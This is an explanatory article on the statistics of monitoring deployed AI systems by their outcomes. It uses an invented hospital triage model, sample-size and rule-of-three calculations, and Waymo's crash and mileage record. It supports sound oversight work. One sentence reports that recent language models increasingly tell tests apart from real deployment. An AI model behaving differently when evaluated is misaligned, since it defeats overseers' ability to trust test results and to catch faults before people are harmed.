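# Statistical power and detection delay in monitoring the outcomes of AI decisions

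## What outcome monitoring can and cannot see

Retrospective monitoring means judging a deployed AI system by the recorded outcomes of its past decisions. A bank's model approves loans, and over the following years some of the borrowers default. A hospital's model decides which patients a doctor sees first, and some patients die. Monitors count the bad outcomes, divide by the number of decisions and compare the result with the rate expected from a working system. They raise an alarm if the observed rate is too high to be plausibly explained by chance.

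Medicine debated the merits of monitoring outcomes long before anyone applied the practice to software. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, first published in 1966, the physician Donabedian (2005) separated three things an assessor might look at: the outcome of care, the process of giving it, and the structure behind it (staff, equipment, organisation). He called outcomes "the ultimate validators of the effectiveness and quality of medical care". Hardly anyone disputes that survival is better than death, and deaths are easy to count. But he also saw three problems that recur with AI: many things besides medical care affect an outcome, decades may pass before it shows, and a bad total doesn't show where the fault lies.

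Outcome monitoring involves an unavoidable delay because its evidence is whether people came to harm, which can't be known until the decisions have taken effect. Even with perfect records and no wait for results, somebody has to get hurt first. If a working system never causes a certain kind of harm, one case may be enough for an alarm. More often the harm happens at some rate anyway, as deaths do in a hospital, so one more death proves nothing, and an excess can be detected only after enough cases. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, warn that patients may already have suffered significant harm by the time clinicians notice a decline in a model's performance. They attribute much of this to manual, sporadic checking. A hospital can fix that, but outcome monitoring would still depend on patients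 being harmed first.

### An invented hospital, and the terms

Every section uses the same example so that readers can compare the numbers. The example is a hospital that uses a triage model to rank arriving patients by urgency. The hospital and all its details are invented.

- The model makes 50,000 decisions a year, or 137 a day.
- When it works as it should, 2% of patients suffer serious harm.
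- A fault raises this to 2.5%.
- The hospital knows each patient's outcome 90 days after the decision.
- One patient group makes up 5% of the cases.

Even when the model is working, 2% of patients suffer serious harm, because they are sick and some would do badly under any triage. A fault that adds half a percentage point to that rate could be as ordinary as a records software update that changes the units in which blood results reach the model, without anyone noticing. A doctor who examined one of the harmed patients usually couldn't tell whether that patient would have been harmed without the fault.

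The 2% is the *baseline rate*, the rate of harm to expect if the system works as it should. The *relative rate* is the actual rate divided by the baseline rate, here 1.25, and *excess harms* are the harms beyond the number expected at the baseline rate. The baseline is given in the example, but real hospitals have to estimate it, for instance from their own records before the model arrived or from a comparable group of patients. Any error in that estimate directly affects the monitoring result. Many deployers may not have a baseline yet. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports views collected at three workshops that the US standards agency NIST held in 2025, and lists performance baselines and thresholds among the gaps. One participant asked whether anybody had established baselines at all.

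*Exposure* is the number of decisions, patients or miles over which harm could have occurred. A count of harms means very little without it. In 2021 the device maker Acclarent added a machine-learning algorithm to TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the device's roughly three years on the market before the change. It has since received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. Without the number of operations in each period, nobody can turn these counts into rates. Surgeons may have used the device far more often after 2021 or become more willing to report trouble with it, and the AI version may also be worse. Reuters adds that such reports may be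 incomplete and do not establish causes. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says they show only that a surgical team was using TruDi when something went wrong.

The hospital's 90 days are its *outcome lag*, the time from a decision until somebody can observe and record its result. *Detection delay* is the time from the start of a fault to the alarm. It includes both the outcome lag and the time needed to collect enough outcomes. Some systems have no usable outcomes, however long one waits. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a systematic review, describes production settings where the true answers arrive late, cost too much or never come, and notes that a clinical system's advice may change the outcome meant to test it.

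The hospital needs a statistical test to judge whether the rate has really gone up, and the test can be wrong in two ways. In a Type I error, it raises an alarm although the model is fine, because more patients than usual did poorly by chance. The probability of this error is the *false-alarm rate*, though when the hospital tests repeatedly, the term can also mean how often false alarms occur over time. A Type II error occurs when the test raises no alarm while a fault is hurting people. *Power* is the probability that the test raises an alarm when harm of a stated size is present.

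A test's power depends on the size of the harm it is meant to detect. A test may be almost certain to catch a doubling of the harm rate and still have little chance of catching a rise from 2% to 2.5%, so a figure of "80% power" is meaningful only if the size of harm is also given. For the same reason, a year without an alarm is reassuring only if the test had good power against the harms people were worried about. With the same data and the same test, a stricter alarm threshold gives fewer false alarms but less power.

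Dolin and colleagues include the size of the harm in the hypothesis. The user chooses a tolerance, τ, which is the largest acceptable fall in performance, and the test checks whether performance has fallen by more than τ since before deployment. Choosing τ is a clinical judgement that a statistician cannot make for the hospital. In the triage example, someone has to decide whether an extra half a percentage point of serious harm is worth an alarm, and most people would say it is.

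### Other ways to check a system

Before release, developers can test a model on cases with known answers. Unlike the failures that outcome monitoring detects, failures in these tests hurt nobody. However, the results may not predict how the model performs in use.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) compares AI benchmarks with car crash tests. Engineers can promise that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h will withstand one at any lower speed, because they have a theory of what causes the damage. Nobody has such a theory for large neural networks, so a good score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases) supports no firm promise about other cases, or even about the same cases worded slightly differently. The researchers took 160 dangerous requests based on AIRBench, a public safety benchmark, with ten from each of 16 categories. They wrote 20 variants of each,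 changing the formatting and surrounding instructions but not the content of the request, and tested them on 11 language models, mostly of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Another language model graded the 35,200 responses, counting refusals as safe. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5% across the variants, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20%. These results need some discounting because the models are small by today's standards, a single automated judge did all the grading, and the gap between the best and worst of 20 variants overstates the typical difference between two of them. The experiment also compared only versions of a test with each other and did not measure harm in actual use. Even so, if switching from lower to upper case can change a safety score, it is hard to see how that score could guarantee safe behaviour in a hospital ward.

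Evidence from conditions closer to real use is suggestive but patchy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Researchers found these errors by testing, so a better test would have caught them. The report also cites medical models with strong benchmark results that still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions, but it does not say how many of the answers were bad. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) covers 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering and finds that systems with strong scores often failed to be reliably useful. Because documented cases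 are not a random sample, they show that this gap exists but not how common it is.

A developer can narrow the gap by checking the assumptions behind a benchmark. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) treats the difference between deployment and benchmark performance as approximately a sum, with one term for each assumption. One assumption might be that real patients describe their symptoms the way the test cases do. The paper proposes ranking the assumptions by how much performance depends on them and checking the important ones in stages before release. Outcome monitoring after release measures the whole sum, including terms nobody thought of, but doesn't show how much each term contributes.

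Another option is to look inside the model. This resembles assessing what Donabedian called structure, and he objected that the link between structure and outcomes is often poorly established. His objection holds for neural networks. Bengio and colleagues report that techniques for explaining a model's internal workings require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them wrongly. Computer scientists also cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, although engineers in older safety-critical industries often have to provide such assurance.

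One can also check each decision as the system makes it. In medicine, the checker may be a second AI model, a "judge", which scores an output against a rubric and can block it before it reaches anyone. This can prevent harm to a patient, whereas counting outcomes detects harm only after it has happened. But the judge catches only the kinds of error its rubric covers, so *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) argues that surveillance for harm cannot rely on agreement with the judge. The judge also needs monitoring, because its developer may update it or someone may revise the rubric. Re-scoring a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled will reveal changes in the judge's behaviour on those cases, but not whether it is still reliable for new patients. The paper therefore recommends that clinicians also review new cases, including outputs that the judge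 accepted.

Such a judge may miss the triage fault if it reads the same record as the model, because a bad ranking can look sensible when the blood results are in the wrong units.

### Why regulators and deployers rely on outcomes

Outcome monitoring appeals to deployers because it can detect harm from causes nobody anticipated. Rao and colleagues give three reasons for monitoring a system after release: to confirm that it works reliably in real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs, and to find unexpected consequences of putting it into a new setting. Their definition of monitoring covers almost any measurement of a system in use, including its servers and its users' behaviour. Counting outcomes is a small part of this, but it is the part that responds to a fault wherever it occurs. Whether the fault is in the model, in the records software, or in nurses having learned to ignore the rankings,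 the rate of bad outcomes rises if enough patients are harmed. Outcome monitoring also avoids a problem with recent language models, which according to Bengio and colleagues increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment. Patients' deaths are recorded whether or not the model can tell the difference.

Monitoring an outcome can catch problems with many different causes, but it misses harms that don't affect that outcome. Death counts, for example, won't show a hospital that patients with kidney stones now wait four hours in pain. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) points out that monitoring is relatively easy once somebody has chosen a metric, but that every method of detecting anomalies needs a definition of an anomaly and may therefore miss unintended consequences. An overall rate can also look healthy while one group of patients does much worse, which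 is why the example includes a group of 5%.

Regulators have a further reason to monitor outcomes, because developers often don't disclose how their systems performed in internal tests. An outsider can count deaths or defaults without seeing the model, provided that somebody shares the records. Sharing can't be assumed in healthcare, where the developer is well placed to track the model's stability but the hospital has the patients. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns that data silos may limit monitoring across organisations.

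Several governments require monitoring. Canada's directive on automated decision-making, which took effect in 2019 and is one of Shen and colleagues' two test cases, requires processes for monitoring outcomes "on a scheduled basis". In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, according to the July 2026 wording on the European Commission's *Article 72* page. The European Commission's *Recital 155* gives the legislators' reasons, which are that providers should learn from experience with their systems and be able to take corrective action "in a timely manner", especially where a system continues to learn after its release. The definition that accompanies *Chapter IX* of the Act refers to identifying any need to "immediately apply" corrective or preventive action. "Immediately" describes how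 soon the provider must act, not how soon it must discover the need to, and Article 72 sets no detection delay, power or false-alarm rate. The Commission must give providers guidance on their monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

The FDA is at an earlier stage. In 2025 it published *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*, a request for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use and how to detect when it drifts. The FDA said that the document set out no regulatory expectations. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

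## How many decisions a test needs, and how many people are harmed meanwhile

The simplest way to monitor the triage model is to test it once, on a number of decisions, n, that the hospital fixes in advance. If n is too small, the hospital can mistake a real fault for bad luck. But each extra decision means another patient triaged by a model that may be faulty, so the hospital wants n to be no larger than necessary.

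### One test against a known baseline

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in a statistics handbook, gives the usual formula for a one-sided test, meaning a test that looks only for a rise:

n = (zα√(p0(1 − p0)) + zβ√(p1(1 − p1)))² / (p1 − p0)²

- p0 is the baseline rate, 0.02 at the hospital.
- p1 is the rate under the fault that the hospital wants to catch, 0.025.
- zα sets the false-alarm rate, α. It is the number of standard deviations above average that a bell-shaped (normal) quantity exceeds with probability α. For 5% it is 1.645.
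- zβ sets the power in the same way, where β is the probability of missing the fault. For 80% power, β is 20% and zβ is 0.842.

The formula follows from how much the observed rate varies by chance. If the true rate is p, the observed rate in n decisions has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). To keep false alarms at 5%, the hospital sets its alarm threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the baseline. To catch the fault 80% of the time, the threshold must also be at least 0.842 standard deviations below the faulty rate. The gap p1 − p0 must therefore be at least the sum of these two distances, and solving for n gives the minimum number of decisions.

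For the hospital, n is about 5,230 decisions. About 105 patients would be seriously harmed if the model works, and about 131 if it is faulty. The threshold is just above 121, so the hospital raises an alarm at 122 or more. Chance alone typically moves the count by ten or eleven in either direction, so a difference of 26 is only just enough to tell a faulty model from a working one.

Halving the effect roughly quadruples n. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of n, so a test that must resolve half the gap needs four times the data. If the fault added a quarter of a percentage point instead of half a point, the hospital would need about 20,200 decisions, or 3.9 times as many. (It isn't exactly four because p1 also appears in the numerator.)

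This table gives the results for four sizes of fault, all with a 2% baseline, a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. The last column is the number of decisions multiplied by the extra rate of harm, p1 − p0.

| Relative rate | Harm rate under the fault | Decisions needed | Days to make them | Excess harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.2% | 31,300 | 228 | 63 |
| 1.25 | 2.5% | 5,230 | 38 | 26 |
| 1.5 | 3% | 1,400 | 10 | 14 |
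| 2 | 4% | 390 | 3 | 8 |

The 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power are conventions, and they may not suit a hospital. At 80% power, the test misses one fault in five. Raising the power to 90% for the 1.25 fault means waiting for about 7,410 decisions, with 37 excess harms in that time. Keeping 80% power but cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% means waiting for about 8,360 decisions, with 42 excess harms, so reducing false alarms for staff means more patients are harmed before the test can detect the fault.

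A monitoring plan can specify a precise trigger without stating its statistical power. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (Ardic and Dinc, 2026) gives an example for a tool that judges from a heart scan whether a narrowed artery restricts blood flow. The accepted range for the tool's positive predictive value, the share of its positive results that are correct, is 0.75 to 0.85. A value below 0.72 in at least 50 consecutive cases might trigger an investigation.

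Suppose the hospital applies this rule to 50 positive results and investigates if 35 or fewer are correct. By the exact binomial probabilities, that happens 6% of the time if the true value is 0.80 and 25% of the time if it is 0.75, a value that is still acceptable. If the value has dropped to 0.70, the rule triggers only 55% of the time. To detect that drop from 0.80 with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, the hospital would need about 109 positive results, more than twice as many. Ardic and Dinc offer their numbers only as an illustration, and they say that plans should set minimum sample sizes and interpret tolerances together with confidence intervals.

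### When the baseline is itself an estimate

The formula treats the 2% as known. Dolin and colleagues distinguish tests that check performance against a fixed specification, such as a regulator's minimum, from tests that compare it with its level before deployment. In the second kind, the earlier level is an estimate with its own chance error, so it isn't known exactly.

For two groups of equal size, the number of decisions needed in each is

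n = (zα√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + zβ√(p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)))² / (p1 − p0)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. For the 1.25 fault this gives about 10,900 decisions in each group, or 21,800 altogether, against 5,230 with a known baseline. Chance now affects both rates, so the difference between them has roughly twice the variance, and the hospital needs twice the data on each side.

Epidemiologists faced the same problem when studying whether factory workers or other exposed groups were dying more often than expected. *Design Considerations*, Breslow and Day's chapter in a handbook from the cancer research agency IARC, finds that comparing two equal groups takes roughly four times as many people as comparing one group with known outside rates.

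The excess harms rise less steeply, from 26 with a known baseline to about 54, because only patients in the faulty group suffer them. A hospital that has outcomes for 50,000 patients from the year before the fault needs only about 5,900 new decisions, with about 30 excess harms. But last year's patients may have been less sick than this year's, which would bias the comparison however many records the hospital had. IARC recommends comparison groups from within the same study, even though they cost more, because they often reduce such bias.

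### The number of people harmed before the test

In the last column of the table, the fault that doubles the harm rate hurts 8 extra people before the test, while the one that raises it by a tenth hurts 63. The smaller fault hurts more people because the hospital needs more than seven months to detect it, compared with three days' worth of decisions for the larger one. If both were left uncorrected for a year, the larger fault would cause 1,000 excess harms and the smaller one 100.

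A short derivation shows what the toll depends on. When harm is rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so p(1 − p) is close to p. Write p1 as R × p0, where R is the relative rate. The sample-size formula then becomes

n ≈ (zα + zβ√R)² / (p0(R − 1)²)

Each decision adds p0(R − 1) excess harms on average. Multiplying n by this amount cancels p0 and one factor of R − 1:

excess harms at the test ≈ (zα + zβ√R)² / (R − 1)

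The approximation includes neither the baseline rate nor the number of decisions per day, so for a given false-alarm rate and power, the toll depends only on how much the fault raises the rate relative to the baseline. The approximation gives tolls of 64, 27, 14 and 8 for the four faults in the table, almost the same as the full calculation.

The next table keeps the relative rate at 1.25 and changes how common the harm is.

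| Baseline rate | Decisions needed | Time at 50,000 a year | Excess harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 420 | 3 days | 21 |
| 2% | 5,230 | 38 days | 26 |
| 0.1% | 107,000 | 2.1 years | 27 |
| 0.01% | 1,070,000 | 21 years | 27 |

The harm in the bottom row is 2,000 times rarer than the harm in the top row, but the test still needs about the same number of victims. A rare harm affects fewer people per year, so the test takes correspondingly longer. If the harm is a death, about 27 extra people die before a single test has good power against a 25% increase. If it is an accident that kills dozens at a time, the test still needs about 27 extra accidents, which is more than anyone would accept.

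Volume doesn't help either, except with the calendar. A chain of hospitals with ten times as many patients would gather its 5,230 decisions in four days instead of 38, and the same 26 or so people would have come to harm. A developer whose system makes millions of decisions a day can truthfully promise to detect a fault within hours, but that isn't a promise to detect it after fewer injuries. (Higher volume can even add to the toll, because more patients pass through the faulty system during the outcome lag.)

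Poor record-keeping increases the number of harms that occur before the test detects a fault. The test uses only recorded harms, so if the hospital records only half of them, the baseline rate appears to be 1% and the faulty rate 1.25%. The test then needs about 10,600 decisions, during which the fault causes 53 excess harms, of which 26 or 27 are recorded.

These figures all assume that the fault was present for every decision in the test. If the records update happened halfway through the 5,230 decisions, the average rate over the whole batch would be 2.25%, and the power would drop from 80% to about 37%. A hospital doesn't know in advance when a fault will start, so it must look at the data repeatedly, which produces extra false alarms unless the test allows for it. The table gives the average number of excess harms by the time of one well-timed test, not the maximum. Even that test will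 miss the fault one time in five, and people will continue to be hurt after a miss.

### Small counts need an exact test

The formulas use the normal curve, which is smooth and symmetrical, to approximate a count of harmed people, which moves in whole numbers and is usually skewed. The difference is small when there are enough harms. Dolin and colleagues give the common rule of thumb that np (the expected number of patients harmed) and n(1 − p) (the expected number unharmed) should both be at least 5.

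The bottom row of the first table passes this check, since the hospital expects 7.8 harms from 390 decisions at a 2% baseline. Even so, the normal approximation is slightly off. It puts the threshold at 13 harms, but the exact binomial probability of 13 or more is 5.3%, just over the limit. An exact test therefore needs a threshold of 14, which gives it about 70% power against a doubling instead of 80%.

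The hospital can fix this with a few more decisions. NIST gives a correction that adds 1/(p1 − p0) to n, which raises 390 to 440. IARC's exact calculations, which use the Poisson distribution for counts of rare events, require 9 expected harms to detect a doubling with 80% power. That is 450 decisions at a 2% baseline, and 9 excess harms rather than 8. IARC also has a more accurate shortcut for the number of harms expected at the baseline rate:

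E = (zα + zβ)² / (4(√R − 1)²)

For a doubling it gives 9.0, in line with the exact result. Dividing E by the baseline rate gives the number of decisions.

When only one or two harms are expected, the normal formula badly underestimates how many excess harms the test needs. Suppose the hospital expects one harm over the whole period. According to IARC's exact tables, the true rate must then be about 5.5 times the baseline for the test to have 80% power, which means 4.5 excess harms. For a fault of that size, the normal formula gives only about 3 excess harms. Someone who relies on it for a rare and dramatic failure will therefore expect an alarm sooner than the test is likely to raise one.

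With an exact test, more data can occasionally mean slightly less power. This happens because a count of harms must be a whole number, so the hospital usually can't set the false-alarm rate at exactly 5% and has to use a lower one. In IARC's tables, a study that expects 10 deaths can detect a relative rate of 1.92 with 80% power, while one that expects 11 can detect only 1.95. Such small differences shouldn't determine the sample size. IARC stresses that power calculations are "essentially approximate", partly because the level of excess risk worth detecting is somewhat arbitrary.

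### Patients who share a doctor or a site

Patients who see the same doctor or attend the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, because they share staff, equipment and clinical habits. A thousand patients from one hospital therefore provide less information about the model than one patient from each of a thousand hospitals. The discussion so far has ignored this by counting every patient as a separate piece of evidence.

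Statisticians allow for this by multiplying n by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients in each cluster (such as one doctor's patients) and ρ is the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters. If each doctor treats 100 patients and ρ is 0.001, the design effect is about 1.1, so the test needs about 10% more data.

Larger clusters increase the required sample size more. Suppose a developer pools results from several hospitals that use the same triage model, with 1,000 patients from each, and compares the total with a fixed national rate of 2%. Even a ρ of 0.001 means that the hospitals' true rates typically differ from the average by 0.44 percentage points, nearly as much as the fault adds. The design effect is 2, so the developer needs about 10,500 decisions from eleven hospitals, instead of the 5,230 from six that it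 would need if patients were independent. The number of excess harms also doubles, to 52.

A developer with only five hospitals cannot reach the required power by adding patients. With ρ at 0.001, patients from five hospitals provide at most as much information as 5/0.001, or 5,000, independent patients, however many each hospital treats, and the test needs 5,230. A developer who ignores the clustering will also get more false alarms than expected. With a design effect of 2, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of about 12%.

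If the baseline comes from the same five hospitals a year earlier, lasting differences between them cancel out, and only changes over time, such as a bad flu season or a nurse shortage at one site, can distort the comparison. These changes can still be large. IARC warns that many data sets vary more than its Poisson calculations assume, which makes the stated probabilities less reliable. Dolin and colleagues reject a rival monitoring method partly because correlations within sites and treatments are widespread in healthcare, but their own tests assume that cases within each period are independent. They acknowledge this assumption and leave dependence over time to future work.

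### What a quiet test shows

If the hospital's test raises no alarm, the test may have had too little power. IARC gives the example of a study in which 20 deaths are expected and 29 or more count as significant at the 5% level. If the true death rate is one and a half times the expected rate, the study has only 60% power. At the 1% level its power is 38%, so the result would usually not be significant.

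A hospital that tests only one week of data, about 960 decisions, has 31% power to detect the 1.25 fault. Even the full test of 5,230 decisions has only 28% power to detect a 10% rise, which would harm 100 extra patients a year.

When a test has good power, the absence of an alarm is some evidence that there is no fault. If the hospital thought beforehand that there was a one in ten chance of the 1.25 fault, a test with 80% power that raises no alarm should lower its estimate to about 2%. But this reassurance covers only faults of that size or larger. Reporting the range of harm rates consistent with the data is usually more informative. If 105 of the 5,230 patients were harmed, as the baseline predicts, the upper 95% confidence limit is still a little over 2.3%, and a true rate that high would mean more than 150 extra harmed patients a year.

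Under Dolin and colleagues' decision rule, performance counts as having stayed within the tolerance τ unless the data refute this, so a hospital could pass simply by collecting very little data. The test therefore can't demonstrate sustained performance as it stands, although they say this kind of test is particularly useful for that purpose.

To show that the model is acceptable, the hospital has to reverse the burden of proof. It assumes that the harm rate is 2.5% or worse and tests whether the data refute this. Drug trials do the same to show that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an old one. At the same 5% significance level and 80% power, the hospital needs about 5,610 decisions, only 7% more than in the original test, and can call the model acceptable if 121 or fewer patients come to harm. A hospital with too few cases now fails the test instead of passing it, which seems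 appropriate for a system that can kill people.

### When no harm has occurred at all

Some harms should never happen, so a single case is enough to raise an alarm. For example, a working triage system might occasionally rank patients badly, but it should never drop one from the queue. It is harder to know what to conclude when no cases have been observed.

In 1983, Hanley and Lippman-Hand described the *rule of three*: if an event has not occurred in n cases, one can be 95% confident that its rate is at most 3/n. If the true rate is p, the probability of n independent cases without the event is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no events. For large n, that rate is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0.

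*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommends the rule for samples above 30, though even with 20 cases it is close, giving 15% when the exact answer is 14%. The article applies the rule to published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gall bladder, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, and Eypasch called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation as the method of choice based on a single study of this kind.

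Drug regulators use the same arithmetic. Under a European Medicines Agency guideline, 100 patients followed for at least a year are acceptable as part of a drug's safety data. If none of them has a serious reaction, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of such reactions at 3% for the year. A post on a BMJ blog uses the same rule to show that researchers must study 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a reaction that affects 1 patient in 1,000. The post adds that most trials have the power to detect benefits but not harms.

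The rule also assumes that someone would have recorded the event if it had happened. A patient who fell out of the triage queue and went home may appear in no record. If such cases go unrecorded, 50,000 decisions without a recorded case are weak evidence that the event is rare. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) list treating missing data as an absence of harm among four basic problems with counts of AI incidents. They recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

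If the records are complete, a year of 50,000 decisions without a dropped patient puts the upper limit at 6 in 100,000. At that rate, the hospital would still expect to drop three patients in another year of the same volume. The figure is three whatever the volume, because the rule sets the limit at three divided by the number of decisions. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the hospital would need three million decisions without a case, which would take 60 years.

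## A real case: how many miles show that driverless cars are safe

Driverless cars are the best-documented test of these calculations, because one company publishes both its crashes and its miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The company opened its service to the public four years later.

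### The 2016 calculation

Road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock first asked how many miles driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. The rule of three applies here, with miles in place of patients, so the answer is three divided by the death rate per mile for human drivers, or 275 million miles.

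The calculation assumes that nobody dies in those miles, that every mile carries the same independent risk, and that the human rate is exactly 1.09. Kalra and Paddock treat the result as a lower bound, because real cars will sometimes be involved in deaths. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of passing this test, and a fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have a 55% chance.

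The separate figure of 8.8 billion miles is how far the cars must drive before anyone can estimate their death rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence. The chance error in a count of deaths is roughly the square root of the count, so the estimate needs about 96 deaths, or (1.96/0.2)². If the cars kill people at the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. Safer cars would have to drive further, because deaths would be less frequent.

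Kalra and Paddock calculate that it takes 11 billion miles to show that driverless cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. A false alarm here means declaring the cars safer when they aren't. The sample-size formula for the triage model gives about 13 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure is lower because they use the safer cars' death rate to calculate all the chance variation.

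| Goal | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than this, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate this rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% lower, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to reach the first mileage figure for deaths and 400 years to reach the one below it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show through test-driving before release that their cars were safe enough in terms of deaths.

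### What Waymo has reported since

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, now has cars driving more than 4 million miles a week without a human driver. At that pace, 275 million miles take about 16 months, but 8.8 billion would still take 42 years. The miles come mostly from Waymo's public taxi service rather than from tests, so the evidence has come largely from use after release.

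In its June update, Waymo (2026) reported on more than 220 million miles driven through the end of March 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer that set off an airbag. A later update on Waymo's data page covers 271.3 million miles through the end of June and reports reductions of 95% and 82%. These comparisons count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

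Waymo says it doesn't report deaths separately because it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a significant difference. *Rise of the machines*, a preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides a human benchmark. In the areas and years it covers, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. The table combines this rate with Waymo's figures. The numbers of Waymo crashes are calculated from the company's percentage reductions and its estimates of crashes avoided.

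| Crash outcome | Human rate per million miles | Expected at the human rate in 271.3 million miles | Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 |
| Airbag set off | 1.61 | 437 | 80 |
| Serious or fatal injury | 0.21 | 58 | 3 |
| Death | 0.022 | 6 | Not reported separately |

Human drivers have about 170 injury crashes for every fatal one, so evidence about injuries builds up far faster than evidence about deaths. Waymo's reductions are also much larger than the 20% in Kalra and Paddock's example, and larger differences take less data to detect. Waymo had three serious crashes, compared with the human figure of 58, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85% below the human figure.

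### What the deaths support

By late August 2026, Waymos had been involved in three fatal collisions, none considered Waymo's fault, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. In two, human drivers rear-ended an empty Waymo. In the third, a human driver reportedly hit a pedestrian, whose body struck the side of an empty Waymo.

Waymo had probably driven about 300 million miles by then. At the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers would have been involved in 6.6 fatal crashes over that distance. If Waymo's true rate were the same, it would still have three or fewer fatal crashes about one time in ten. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 90% below the human rate to about 30% above it. The record makes it unlikely that Waymo's rate is far higher than the human rate, but doesn't show that it is lower.

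With two fatal crashes instead of three, the result would have been significant at the 5% level. If Waymo really cuts fatal crashes by 80%, about 290 million miles should be enough to show it with 80% power. Showing a 50% cut would take about 900 million miles, and showing a 20% cut would take about 6.5 billion.

The choice of benchmark matters as much as chance here. Kalra and Paddock's national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles implies 3.3 expected deaths in 300 million miles, which would make Waymo look no better than average. That rate counts people killed rather than vehicles involved, and it includes freeways and rural roads. Teoh and colleagues' figure is a closer match, although it doesn't cover Atlanta and isn't adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

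The human benchmark includes drivers who weren't at fault, so it would be unfair to leave out the three crashes just because Waymo didn't cause them. A fairer comparison would count only the crashes that each side caused. If human drivers are at fault in half of their fatal crashes, we would expect them to cause 3.3 in 300 million miles, with a 4% chance of causing none. Waymo caused none, which is encouraging, but the half is a guess, and choosing a measure after seeing the crashes makes a favourable result easier to find.

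Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is evidence about deaths, but it depends on how realistic the simulation is and covers only crashes that humans had, not new kinds that the software might cause.

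### Zero crashes in Atlanta

Waymo's June update included Atlanta for the first time, with 5.4 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious or fatal crashes over that distance, and Waymo had none. If its cars were as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of seeing none would be e^−1.2, or 30%. By the rule of three, the data are compatible with a crash rate as high as 2.5 times the human rate.

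Even zero serious crashes, the lowest possible count, could not have shown that Waymo was better on this measure. To show that, a fleet with no serious crashes would have to drive about 13.5 million miles in Atlanta, the distance over which human drivers would be expected to have three. By the end of June, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles there, still without a serious crash, while human drivers would be expected to have 1.9. If Waymo were only as safe as human drivers, it would have no serious crashes over that distance 15% of the time. Waymo's data page lists the result as a 100% reduction, which is arithmetically correct but could easily mislead a reader who doesn't check the expected count.

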